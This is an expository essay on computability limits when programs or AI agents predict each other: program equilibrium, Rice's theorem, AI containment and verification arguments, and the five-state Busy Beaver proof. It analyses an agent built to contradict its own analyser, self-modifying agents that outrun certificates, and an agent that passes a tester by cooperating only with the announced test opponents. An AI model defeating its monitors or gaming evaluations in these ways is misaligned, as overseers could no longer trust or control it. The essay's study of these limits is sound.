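# Undecidability and the practical limits on AI agents that reason about each other

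## Why no program can predict every other program

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer could answer given unlimited time and memory. One of its central results, known by the early 1950s, is that no program can correctly work out what every other program will do. The result has drawn new interest because software agents now act on behalf of people and companies, and one agent may be able to read another's code before dealing with it. Some authors conclude from the theorem that AI agents cannot reliably predict one another. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the theorem covers and on what else could stop an analyser, meaning any program, model or person that tries to work out what another program will do.

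### A game between programs

Most work on agents that read each other's code uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are the traditional ones, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also uses. The row player's points come first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
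|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Each player gets 1 point, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

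Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the players with computer programs and gave each program the other's text as data. He took the idea from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own programs, encoded as numbers, written on their foreheads. Howard's example, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each meet every other program once. Under his payoffs, which differ slightly from those in the table (2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator), each MIRROR copy earns 13 points and each defector 9. With the table's payoffs, the scores are 17 and 9. To show that a program can contain a check for its own text, which sounds circular, Howard printed a working one in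 37 lines of BASIC. As his article went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

Tennenholtz (2004) later named this stable outcome in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of MIRROR are a program equilibrium because each player earns 3, while a player who submits any other text makes the opponent defect and earns at most 1. Tennenholtz also proved that in any game with finitely many strategies, program equilibria can produce every feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player.

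Comparing texts is a crude test, though. Howard pointed out that adding one space to a line makes a different program, so two players with the same intentions would defect against each other. A player would rather submit "cooperate if the other program behaves as mine does", or simply "cooperate if the other program will cooperate with me". van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, therefore separate a program's text from its meaning, and they note that whether two programs have the same meaning is, in general, undecidable.

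### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Suppose such a program H existed. We could then use H to write a program q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs that p stops, q loops forever. If H outputs that p runs forever, q stops. When given its own text, q would therefore stop exactly when it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936),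 but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), which contains the short proof above, questions the attribution.

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result beyond halting. He proved that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its author wrote it. "Cooperates when it meets this opponent" is semantic. "Contains an if-statement" is a property of the text, and a text search can check it. "Is identical to my own text" is also a property of the text, which is why MIRROR always reaches a decision.

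For cooperation the proof is short enough to give in full. Take any machine M and any input x, and write this agent:

```
agent(opponent's text):
    run M on x and throw away the result
    return Cooperate
```

If M stops on x, the agent gets to its last line and cooperates with everybody. Otherwise, M runs forever and the agent never makes a move, so the agent cooperates if and only if M stops on x.

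Suppose we had a perfect predictor, a program that reads any agent and any opponent and always answers correctly whether the agent will cooperate. We could then solve the halting problem. Given M and x, we could mechanically write out the agent's text, without running M, and give it to the predictor. The predictor would answer "yes" if M stops on x and "no" otherwise. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect predictor exists.

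The game's organiser could object that an agent that never moves has broken the rules, and assign it a default move. If the default is defection, the argument still holds. If the default is cooperation, changing the agent's last line to "return Defect" makes predicting defection as hard as predicting whether M stops. The original agent also supports the remark by van der Hoek and colleagues about comparing meanings, because it behaves exactly like an always-cooperating program if and only if M stops on x.

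The agent in this proof ignores its opponent, does nothing hostile, and has no information that anyone is analysing it. It is hard to predict only because M can be any computation. For example, M might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in number theory and stop if it finds one. Predicting the agent's move would then settle the conjecture.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about a single method that has to be right about all programs. Each part of that description matters.

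Particular programs can be very easy to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the code for CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore the opponent's text and return "cooperate" and "defect" respectively. Anyone who reads that code knows what these agents will do against every opponent. Formally, whether one given agent cooperates with one given opponent is always decidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. Finding out which one is correct may be hard, but the theorem does not address that difficulty.

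Restricted classes of programs can be decidable too. Tennenholtz let players write only in a small language without loops, so every program stops and anyone can find out what it does by running it. Van der Hoek and colleagues confined players to finite decision trees whose branches depend on what the other players do. Whether a set of these strategies has any consistent outcome is decidable but NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers the question quickly in every case. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricted the opponents instead, and showed that players who know each other's algorithms can act rationally if they keep to a certain subset of solvable games and to opponents whose algorithms are themselves rational. In recent formal work, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026)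 still begins with a restriction of this kind, assuming that every program in the game stops when it meets any other.

Requiring programs to stop is not quite enough to let one player predict every other. Howard considered the natural approach, in which a program simulates its opponent, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever. Suppose that each instead simulates its opponent for N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. For any such program, somebody can write another with a larger N that predicts it correctly, and the same is true of that program. Every program in this hierarchy therefore has a predictor, but, as Howard put it, there is "no godlike program superior to all others".

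The theorem does not apply to machines with finite memory, which include every physical computer. A machine with n bits of memory, input included, can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is deterministic and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so an analyser can determine whether it will stop by watching it for 2ⁿ steps. But with only 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which would take a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second more than 10⁷² seconds. A time limit is a more practical restriction. If the rules give each agent a million steps, an analyser with somewhat more than a million can run the agent and see what it does. An opponent with the same million steps cannot, in general, do this and still have time to act on the result.

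The theorem is about the worst case, the hardest program that an analyser could be given. Theorems of a different kind address how often hard programs turn up among those it is actually given.

### Yes, no and unknown

An analyser may also answer "unknown". Rice's theorem rules out a program that always stops with a correct "yes" or "no", but it allows one that always stops with "yes", "no" or "unknown" and is correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no". Practical tools for checking software depend heavily on being able to answer "unknown".

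Take an analyser that runs an agent for a million steps against a given opponent and then reports whether it cooperated.

| Agent | What it really does | Analyser's output |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates at once | Cooperates | Yes |
| Defects at once | Defects | No |
| Computes for 1,000 steps, then cooperates | Cooperates | Yes |
| Computes for a billion steps, then cooperates | Cooperates | Unknown |
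| Computes forever | Never moves | Unknown |

An analyser is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property in question, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. This analyser is sound because it outputs "yes" only after running the agent until it cooperates. The fourth row shows that it is incomplete. A larger step budget would fix that row, but the analyser would still miss agents that compute for longer than the new budget before cooperating. More sophisticated analysers can recognise many endless loops from a program's text, so they can correctly answer "no" in some cases like the fifth row.

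No analyser that always stops can be both sound and complete for cooperation over all programs. If one were, it would certify exactly the agents that cooperate, which would make it the perfect predictor that the proof excluded. Dropping any one of the three requirements makes the others easy to meet. An analyser that always outputs "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always outputs "yes" is complete but unsound. One that runs the agent with no step limit, and outputs "yes" if it ever cooperates, is both sound and complete, but it never stops on an agent that computes forever. Knowing that a tool is sound is therefore of little use without knowing how often it returns "unknown" on the programs people give it.

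In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates because of a false "yes" gets 0 points, when defecting would have earned it 1. A player that defects on "unknown" avoids that risk, but if the opponent was ready to cooperate with anyone it could count on, both may end up with 1 point instead of 3. "Unknown" also does not mean "no". Duclaux and colleagues note that, for agents that search for proofs about each other, failing to find a proof that the opponent cooperates is different from finding a proof that it does not.

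### Three limits

Three quite different limits can prevent an analyser from predicting an agent, and they need to be distinguished because the resulting failures look much the same from the outside.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose an agent runs an arbitrary program M and cooperates only after M halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent cooperates would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

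A compute limit applies when a question is decidable, or at least has an answer that somebody could find, but finding it takes more time or memory than the analyser has. Critch and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a fixed number of characters, that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot and gets nothing, because proving even the obvious fact that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

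Opacity is a different problem, in which the code or the weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) are fully visible but nobody has a short description of them from which to predict behaviour. Suppose an agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, is an ordinary neural network of fixed size. Computing its response to one input takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so that response is decidable, and anybody with the weights can compute it. But they cannot tell from reading the weights how the network will respond to inputs they have not tried. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such policies with submitted code, which people can inspect, test and in some cases formally verify.

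These limits also have different remedies. More hardware helps with a compute limit but not with a computability limit, which requires restricting the programs or accepting "unknown" as an answer. Neither more hardware nor a restricted language explains what a trained network's weights mean. The ten cases that follow each describe a program or a group of analysts trying to work out what another program will do, and which of these limits, if any, they ran into.

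## An agent built to contradict whoever analyses it

The hardest agent to analyse is one whose author already has a copy of the analyser. Suppose a program called ANALYSER reads an agent's text and an opponent's text, then outputs "cooperates" or "defects". The author pastes all of its code into this agent, here called CONTRARY:

```
CONTRARY(opponent's text):
    me = my own text
    p = ANALYSER(me, opponent's text)
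    if p is "cooperates": return Defect
    if p is "defects":    return Cooperate
    otherwise:            return Defect
```

When ANALYSER runs on CONTRARY and some opponent, the copy of ANALYSER inside CONTRARY runs on the same two texts, so it does the same thing. If ANALYSER outputs "cooperates", CONTRARY defects. If it outputs "defects", CONTRARY cooperates. If it outputs "unknown", CONTRARY defects, which ANALYSER has failed to predict. If ANALYSER runs forever, so does CONTRARY, and there is no prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how ANALYSER works. A cleverer analyser doesn't help, because CONTRARY can be rebuilt with a copy of it.

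CONTRARY needs access to its own code, and Howard's MIRROR showed that a program can have this. On an ordinary computer, a program can copy its own code from memory, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

Randomness doesn't make the analyser reliable either. Suppose ANALYSER outputs "cooperates" with probability p and "defects" otherwise, with fresh coin flips on every run. Its prediction is right only when the outer run and the inner run disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), at most one half.

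However, CONTRARY is certain to defeat only the analyser it contains. If ANALYSER always stops, so does CONTRARY, and anyone else can find its move by running it. ANALYSER's author could add a line that checks for CONTRARY's text and outputs the right answer, though CONTRARY's author could then build a new agent around the amended version. Although every analyser fails on some agent, no single agent makes all of them fail. In a program game, CONTRARY's author would also need to have the opponent's analyser in advance or write code that finds it in the opponent's text during play.

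### What people have concluded from it

The idea is older than the debate about AI safety. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* argued in the 1960s that in a certain kind of situation nobody could predict, even in principle, what a person would do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a related result from economics, that a computer cannot perfectly forecast an economy if the people in it know the computer's forecasting program.

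Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their program runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people, so it does harm if and only if T stops. The program is not a self-contradicting agent. The proof is the previous section's with "harms" in place of "cooperates", and it shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone. To apply this to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, they assume that it must be able to simulate any other program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can write a control program that blocks a superintelligence exactly when it would do harm.

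The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The objection is a good one. A laptop can simulate any program that fits in its memory, but a laptop that is only running a clock is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine, and CSER replies that we hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. The same objection weakens the claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably.

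CSER overstates one point when it claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The previous section's program, which searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, is only a few lines long.

Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption also describes some agents well. An agent that runs whatever code its opponent submits can end up computing anything, even if its own code is short and fully understood. No analyser can predict such an agent against every possible opponent. The agent's author can avoid this by preventing it from running the opponent's code, or by limiting the number of steps it runs.

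In *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong applied the argument to agents that read each other's code. The contributor was puzzled by thought experiments in which agent A learns from agent B's source code that B has some property. By Rice's theorem, the contributor wrote, A cannot do this reliably for arbitrary B. The contributor concluded that one agent couldn't blackmail another, because it couldn't tell which decision theory (rule for making choices) the other used, even if the two were clones. One reply pointed out that some particular programs can still be analysed, since a program consisting only of "return 0" plainly halts. Another mentioned programming languages whose compilers accept only programs that stop.

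Clones are the easiest case. MIRROR recognises a copy of itself by comparing texts, without analysing the copy's decision theory. A less careful reply dismissed Turing's proof, arguing that it forbids the solver from ever solving paradoxes. Letting the analyser output "paradox" wouldn't change much, because CONTRARY's last line covers that answer too, and "paradox" doesn't predict a move.

### Certainty is a high bar

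*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Whoever checks a proof or a program might make a mistake, so each checker needs another checker. The chain typically ends with a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of further obstacles. He concludes that nobody can verify an AI with 100% accuracy, even in theory, but that more checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

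This regress applies equally to every theorem in mathematics, including Rice's, so it gives no reason to think that AI agents are harder to predict than other programs. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that his own argument is subject to the regress. Brcic and Yampolskiy later concluded that deductive impossibility results like this rule out 100% guarantees. Similarly, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in their 2016 preprint, but in the 2021 version they wrote "total containment" and allowed that, at best, people could decide whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small error rate.

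A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can tolerate a small error rate. Suppose the player can either cooperate with an opponent that the analyser has certified or settle for mutual defection, which earns 1 point. If a certificate is wrong with probability e, cooperating earns 3(1 − e) points on average, which is more than 1 whenever e is below two thirds. With an error rate of 1%, it earns 2.97.

### Building agents from proved parts

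Melo and colleagues use the self-contradicting agent to argue that people should build systems out of parts that come with proofs, instead of trying to certify arbitrary finished systems. They start from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property, and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Anything a designer makes by applying those operations to those models then has the property too.

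Another proposal is to add a filter. A judge function checks each output before the system releases it, and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock output. Suppose a purchasing agent has an outer shell that blocks every payment above $100. Anybody who reads the shell can be sure the agent never pays more than that, even if the program inside is CONTRARY. The shell works because it checks the inner program's output instead of trying to predict it.

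The inner program must therefore stop, so Melo and colleagues want to force it to halt after a fixed number of steps. This matters most for a language model placed in a loop. They acknowledge that writing the judge function remains the main practical difficulty. They also say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) says, as did its 2024 preprint, that ensuring the decidability of halting also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties. That also requires a cap on the length of the input. Consider an agent that runs an arbitrary machine M for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text, defects if M has stopped by then, and cooperates otherwise. This agent always stops, and anyone can find its move against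 a given opponent by running it. But it cooperates with every opponent if and only if M never stops, so no algorithm can decide for all such agents whether they always cooperate. The neural networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example have a cap on input length, and the organiser of a program game could impose one too.

### The same agent with a time limit

To contradict an analyser, CONTRARY has to run it to the end and then act on the result, so it needs more steps than the analyser used. Suppose an analyser can use up to 1,000,000 steps and uses 10 of them to follow each step of an agent. It stops when the agent moves or reaches the agent's step limit, and outputs "unknown" if its own steps run out first. The organiser enters "Defect" for any agent that doesn't move within its step limit.

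| CONTRARY's step limit | What CONTRARY does | Analyser's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reaches its limit with the inner analyser still running, so the organiser enters Defect | "Defects", which is correct |
| 1,000,000 | Reaches its limit just before it can act on the inner analyser's output, so the organiser enters Defect | "Unknown" |
| 2,000,000 | Gets "unknown" after about 1,000,000 steps and defects | "Unknown" |

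The analyser is never wrong here. In the first row, it has enough steps to follow CONTRARY to its limit, so it predicts CONTRARY correctly. In the other rows, it runs out of steps and outputs "unknown".

A cleverer analyser might not need to follow the agent step by step, but CONTRARY still limits how quickly it can answer correctly. Suppose CONTRARY has 1,000,000 steps and needs 1,000 of them to fetch its text and return a move. If the analyser answers "cooperates" or "defects" within 999,000 steps, CONTRARY has time to do the opposite, so a correct answer must take more than 999,000. Complexity theorists use the same argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs with sufficiently more time can decide more questions.

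Two agents with equal budgets therefore cannot count on predicting or contradicting each other. But this matters only for agents that use a large part of their budget. With the figures above, following an agent that cooperates after 1,000 steps takes the analyser 10,000 steps, or 1% of its budget. An author who wants an equally powerful opponent to predict the agent can keep the agent's computation short.

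Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, describe Scriven's argument as independent of any limit on how much calculation the predictor can do. For programs, the table shows that the outcome depends on that limit. Melo and colleagues describe a regress in which establishing a property of one finite computer takes a much larger one, and checking that one takes a larger one still. A game between two agents needs only the first step of this regress, which an organiser could supply by giving a checker ten times the agents' computing budget. Melo and colleagues suggest capping the number of possible states at something like 2⁸⁰, which a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second could go through in two weeks if each state took one step.

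A time limit also answers a complaint by Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the containment paper. In IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, he says nobody could tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. If the algorithm has a limit of a million steps, people have to wait at most a million steps to find out.

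### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finite hardware does not avoid the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and a finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them.

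The proof turns a machine's run into a structure. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a grid of times and tape cells, M's starting position, its rules for moving from one time to the next, and a time at which M stops. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could decide whether a sentence is true in some finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and the sentences as safety claims, and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a safety claim holds across all finite hardware.

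The theorem is correct, but it applies to structures of every finite size at once. Gumbau Mezquita says that certifying any one fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search. An agent in a program game runs on one machine, under one step limit, against one opponent. Even checking how it treats every opponent of up to 10,000 characters involves only a finite list. Gumbau Mezquita demands a guarantee for every size because an agent that modifies itself might turn into any finite configuration, but a memory limit would rule out all but finitely many of those.

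The remaining limit is compute. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking a property of one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. He gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. This worst-case result has little bearing on an agent that makes its move within a few thousand steps, because an analyser can run it.

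### An agent that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita's strongest point is that a certificate covers one program text, but an agent that rewrites itself will later run a different one. He models self-modification as a computable function that takes a program and returns its next version. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as having or lacking the property. One condition is that the update makes at least one program lose the property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to "keeps its status after the update", which is itself a semantic property.

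He then infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program already certified as safe will still be safe after its next update. His own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, the property is stopping on every input, and the update turns each program into one that stops on no input except possibly 0. Every program that had the property loses it, so the correct prediction for a certified program is always "no". The general question is hard only because it is hard to tell which programs had the property to begin with.

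A different example supports his conclusion, though. In it, every agent in a family cooperates with everybody today. Each one carries the text of some machine M, and its update replaces it with an agent that runs M and then cooperates. Anyone can read what these agents do today, but an agent's successor will cooperate only if its M halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every M. Companies whose agents deal with each other for months would face this problem whenever one side could install a new version between deals.

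Those dealing with an agent could compare its text with the certified version before each deal, and analyse it again if it has changed. Gumbau Mezquita objects that analysis takes time, so a new version that starts work at once will act for a while without a certificate. That is true, but they can refuse to deal with it until the analysis ends. The analysis may also return "unknown", and the old certificate doesn't cover the new version.

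Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that lasting certificates are available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The program inside the purchasing agent's $100 shell could change every day, and the limit would hold for every future version as long as the updates could not alter the shell. He concedes, when discussing monitors that surround an agent, that his theorem may no longer apply if designers restrict the permitted updates, though the agent would give up some self-improvement. Designers could also require a formal proof of safety with every update. He notes that the agent would then lose safe actions whose proofs are too long for the checker. That is a real loss, but the agent could still change.

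His theorem about supervisors has a similar weakness. In a chain of AIs that each supervise the next, he argues, the one at the top always lacks a certificate, because any adequate supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying AI. But a program that checks proofs can be small and never change. He dismisses simpler supervisors because they can observe only finitely many of the agent's responses. This does limit testing. If a tester announces a list of 100 opponents, an author can write an agent that passes every test by cooperating with those 100 and defects against everybody else. An analyser that reads the code would find the list, however, and could tell from the single line "return Cooperate" what an agent does against infinitely many opponents. Gumbau Mezquita ends by calling it an empirical question whether any particular system's evolution ever leads to such an undetected failure.

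### What contradiction earns

Suppose CONTRARY plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates when its analyser outputs "cooperates" and defects otherwise. CONTRARY contains a copy of that analyser and has enough steps to run it.

| Analyser's output | Opponent's move | CONTRARY's move | CONTRARY's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperates" | Cooperate | Defect | 5 |
| "Defects" | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
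| "Unknown" | Defect | Defect | 1 |

An analyser that commits to an answer only when it is right outputs "unknown" for CONTRARY, which then gets 1 point. An agent whose whole text is "return Cooperate" would get 3 points from the same opponent.

CONTRARY can do better only against an analyser that makes mistakes. Suppose the analyser wrongly outputs "cooperates" with probability q and outputs "unknown" otherwise, and CONTRARY's inner copy always gives the same output as the analyser. CONTRARY then earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, on average, which exceeds 3 only if the analyser is wrong more than half the time. CONTRARY is a bad choice for scoring points against an opponent that refuses to cooperate with programs it cannot analyse. The Linux kernel similarly refuses to load programs that its checker cannot approve.

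Being unpredictable helps in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose every time. A player can avoid this by tossing the coin, which takes much less work than obtaining and running the opponent's analyser.

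## Five-state Turing machines

The programs in this case are all 16.7 trillion Turing machines with five states. Nobody wrote them to defeat an analyser, or for any other purpose. In 2024 a group of volunteers, most of them working outside universities, finished determining which of these machines stop and which run forever.

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, with its head over one cell. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine stops if the entry is empty. A five-state machine has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. The size of the table is the only restriction, so the machine can loop and use any amount of tape.

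This is the five-state machine that runs longest before stopping. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, left, go to A |

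If the machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it stops after 47,176,870 steps, the first time it reads a 0 in state E.

### The Busy Beaver value

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver value S(n) in 1962. It is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when started on a tape of 0s, not counting machines that never stop.

No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. Given an n-state machine, one could compute S(n), run the machine for that many steps, and conclude that it will run forever if it hasn't stopped by then. Starting on a blank tape doesn't make the halting problem easier, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

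Each value of S is a number, though, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving what it is. In 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) = 47,176,870.

To prove that 47,176,870 steps is the longest a five-state machine can run before stopping, somebody has to show that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. A computer can run a machine for 47 million steps in moments, so the machines that stop are easy to check, but it is hard to prove that the rest never stop.

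### Sorting 181 million machines

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the volunteers reduced the number of machines they had to check. They started with an empty table, ran the machine until it reached a missing entry, made one copy for each way of filling that entry in, and repeated this with each copy. Entries that a machine never uses stay empty, so one check can cover many machines. For example, if the first entry is "write 0, right, stay in A", the machine moves right forever whatever the other nine entries are, so one check covers 21⁹ machines, about 794 billion. The volunteers also kept only one of any group of machines that differ just in the names of their states or in having left and right swapped. That left 181,385,789 machines.

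They ran each of these through a sequence of programs called deciders. A decider always stops and returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown", so it is a sound but incomplete analyser. If a decider returned "unknown", they ran the machine through the next one.

| Method | Machines that never halt | Machines that halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Small windows around the head | 6,005,142 | 0 |
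| Repeated blocks on the tape | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata, plain and weighted | 40 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

Loop detection alone settled 96.7% of the machines. Some looping machines return to exactly the same state, head position and tape, but more often the same pattern recurs further along the tape as the machine moves steadily into untouched 0s. Of the machines that stop, 99.97% do so within 130 steps.

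### How a decider proves that a machine never halts

Some machines never halt and never loop either. Here is a three-state example.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, left, go to B | write 1, right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, left, stay in B |
| C | stop | write 1, right, go to A |

This machine builds a block of 1s. In state A it moves right across the block, adds a 1 at the end and turns back. In state B it moves left and adds a 1 at the other end. In state C it checks the next cell and stops if it finds a 0. A person can see that this cell is always inside the block, so the machine never stops. But a loop detector finds no loop, because each trip is longer than the last.

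The window decider instead looks for a set of situations that contains the starting one and every situation that follows from any in the set, but none in which the machine halts. A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set may contain situations that never arise. This is called over-approximation, and many tools that check ordinary software rely on it.

For this machine, a window of three cells is enough to cover the cell under the head and its two neighbours. The notation "0 B1 1" means that the machine is in state B and reads a 1, with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right. The starting window is 0 A0 0. The table entry is "write 1, left, go to B", so the next window is ? B0 1, where the question mark is the cell that has just come into view. The decider doesn't store the tape outside the window, only a list of every symbol that has gone out of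 view on the left, plus 0 for untouched tape. The new cell must hold one of those symbols, so the decider adds a window for each. So far the list contains only 0, which gives 0 B0 1.

The decider carries on in this way, with a similar list for the right-hand side. Whenever a list gains a symbol, it goes back over the earlier windows. It ends with these eleven:

| State | Windows |
|---|---|
| A | 0 A0 0, 1 A0 0, 1 A0 1, 1 A1 0, 1 A1 1 |
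| B | 0 B0 1, 1 B0 1, 0 B1 1, 1 B1 1 |
| C | 1 C1 0, 1 C1 1 |

No new window follows from any of these, and none has state C reading a 0, so the machine never halts. Two of the windows, 1 A0 1 and 1 B0 1, never occur in a real run because the 1s form an unbroken block. They don't affect the result here, but if an impossible window had shown state C reading a 0, the decider would have had to return "unknown". A wider window excludes more impossible cases but takes more computation. The decider always stops because only 24 windows of this size exist.

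The plain form of this method settled 5,117,863 of the five-state machines. It settled another 887,093 when each tape cell also stored a short record of the head's earlier visits.

Finding a suitable set can take a long search, but checking one is quick. For 40 of the machines, the volunteers did the search beforehand and put the sets into the proof, which only has to check them. An agent's developer could likewise submit it with a set that proves something about its behaviour, so that an opponent would only have to check the set.

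### The last thirteen, and who checks the proof

Thirteen machines remained that no decider could settle. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually loops, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no computer could find the loop by running the machine. Each round of the loop takes more than 8 billion steps. Another, Skelet #17, needed a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. "Skelet" is the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose 2003 program left 43 five-state machines unsettled.

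With this many cases, a mistake in one decider could invalidate the whole result. Brady had examined the last machines in his S(4) proof through "voluminous printouts of their histories", and readers had to trust his judgement. For S(5), an anonymous contributor called mxdys completed a proof in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The proof built on two years of the volunteers' work, and two of them, Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen, supplied 12 of the 13 individual proofs. Coq checks that the deciders are sound, then runs them on all 181,385,789 machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to read only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. According to the July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate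 nearly all of the proof into Lean, a different proof checker. The last missing part followed on 25 July.

The result covers only machines that start on a blank tape. An agent in a program game starts with its opponent's text as input, and S(5) doesn't determine what a five-state machine does with such input. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine is universal, meaning it can run any program written on its tape. If one is, no algorithm can decide for every starting tape whether that machine stops.

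### Six states

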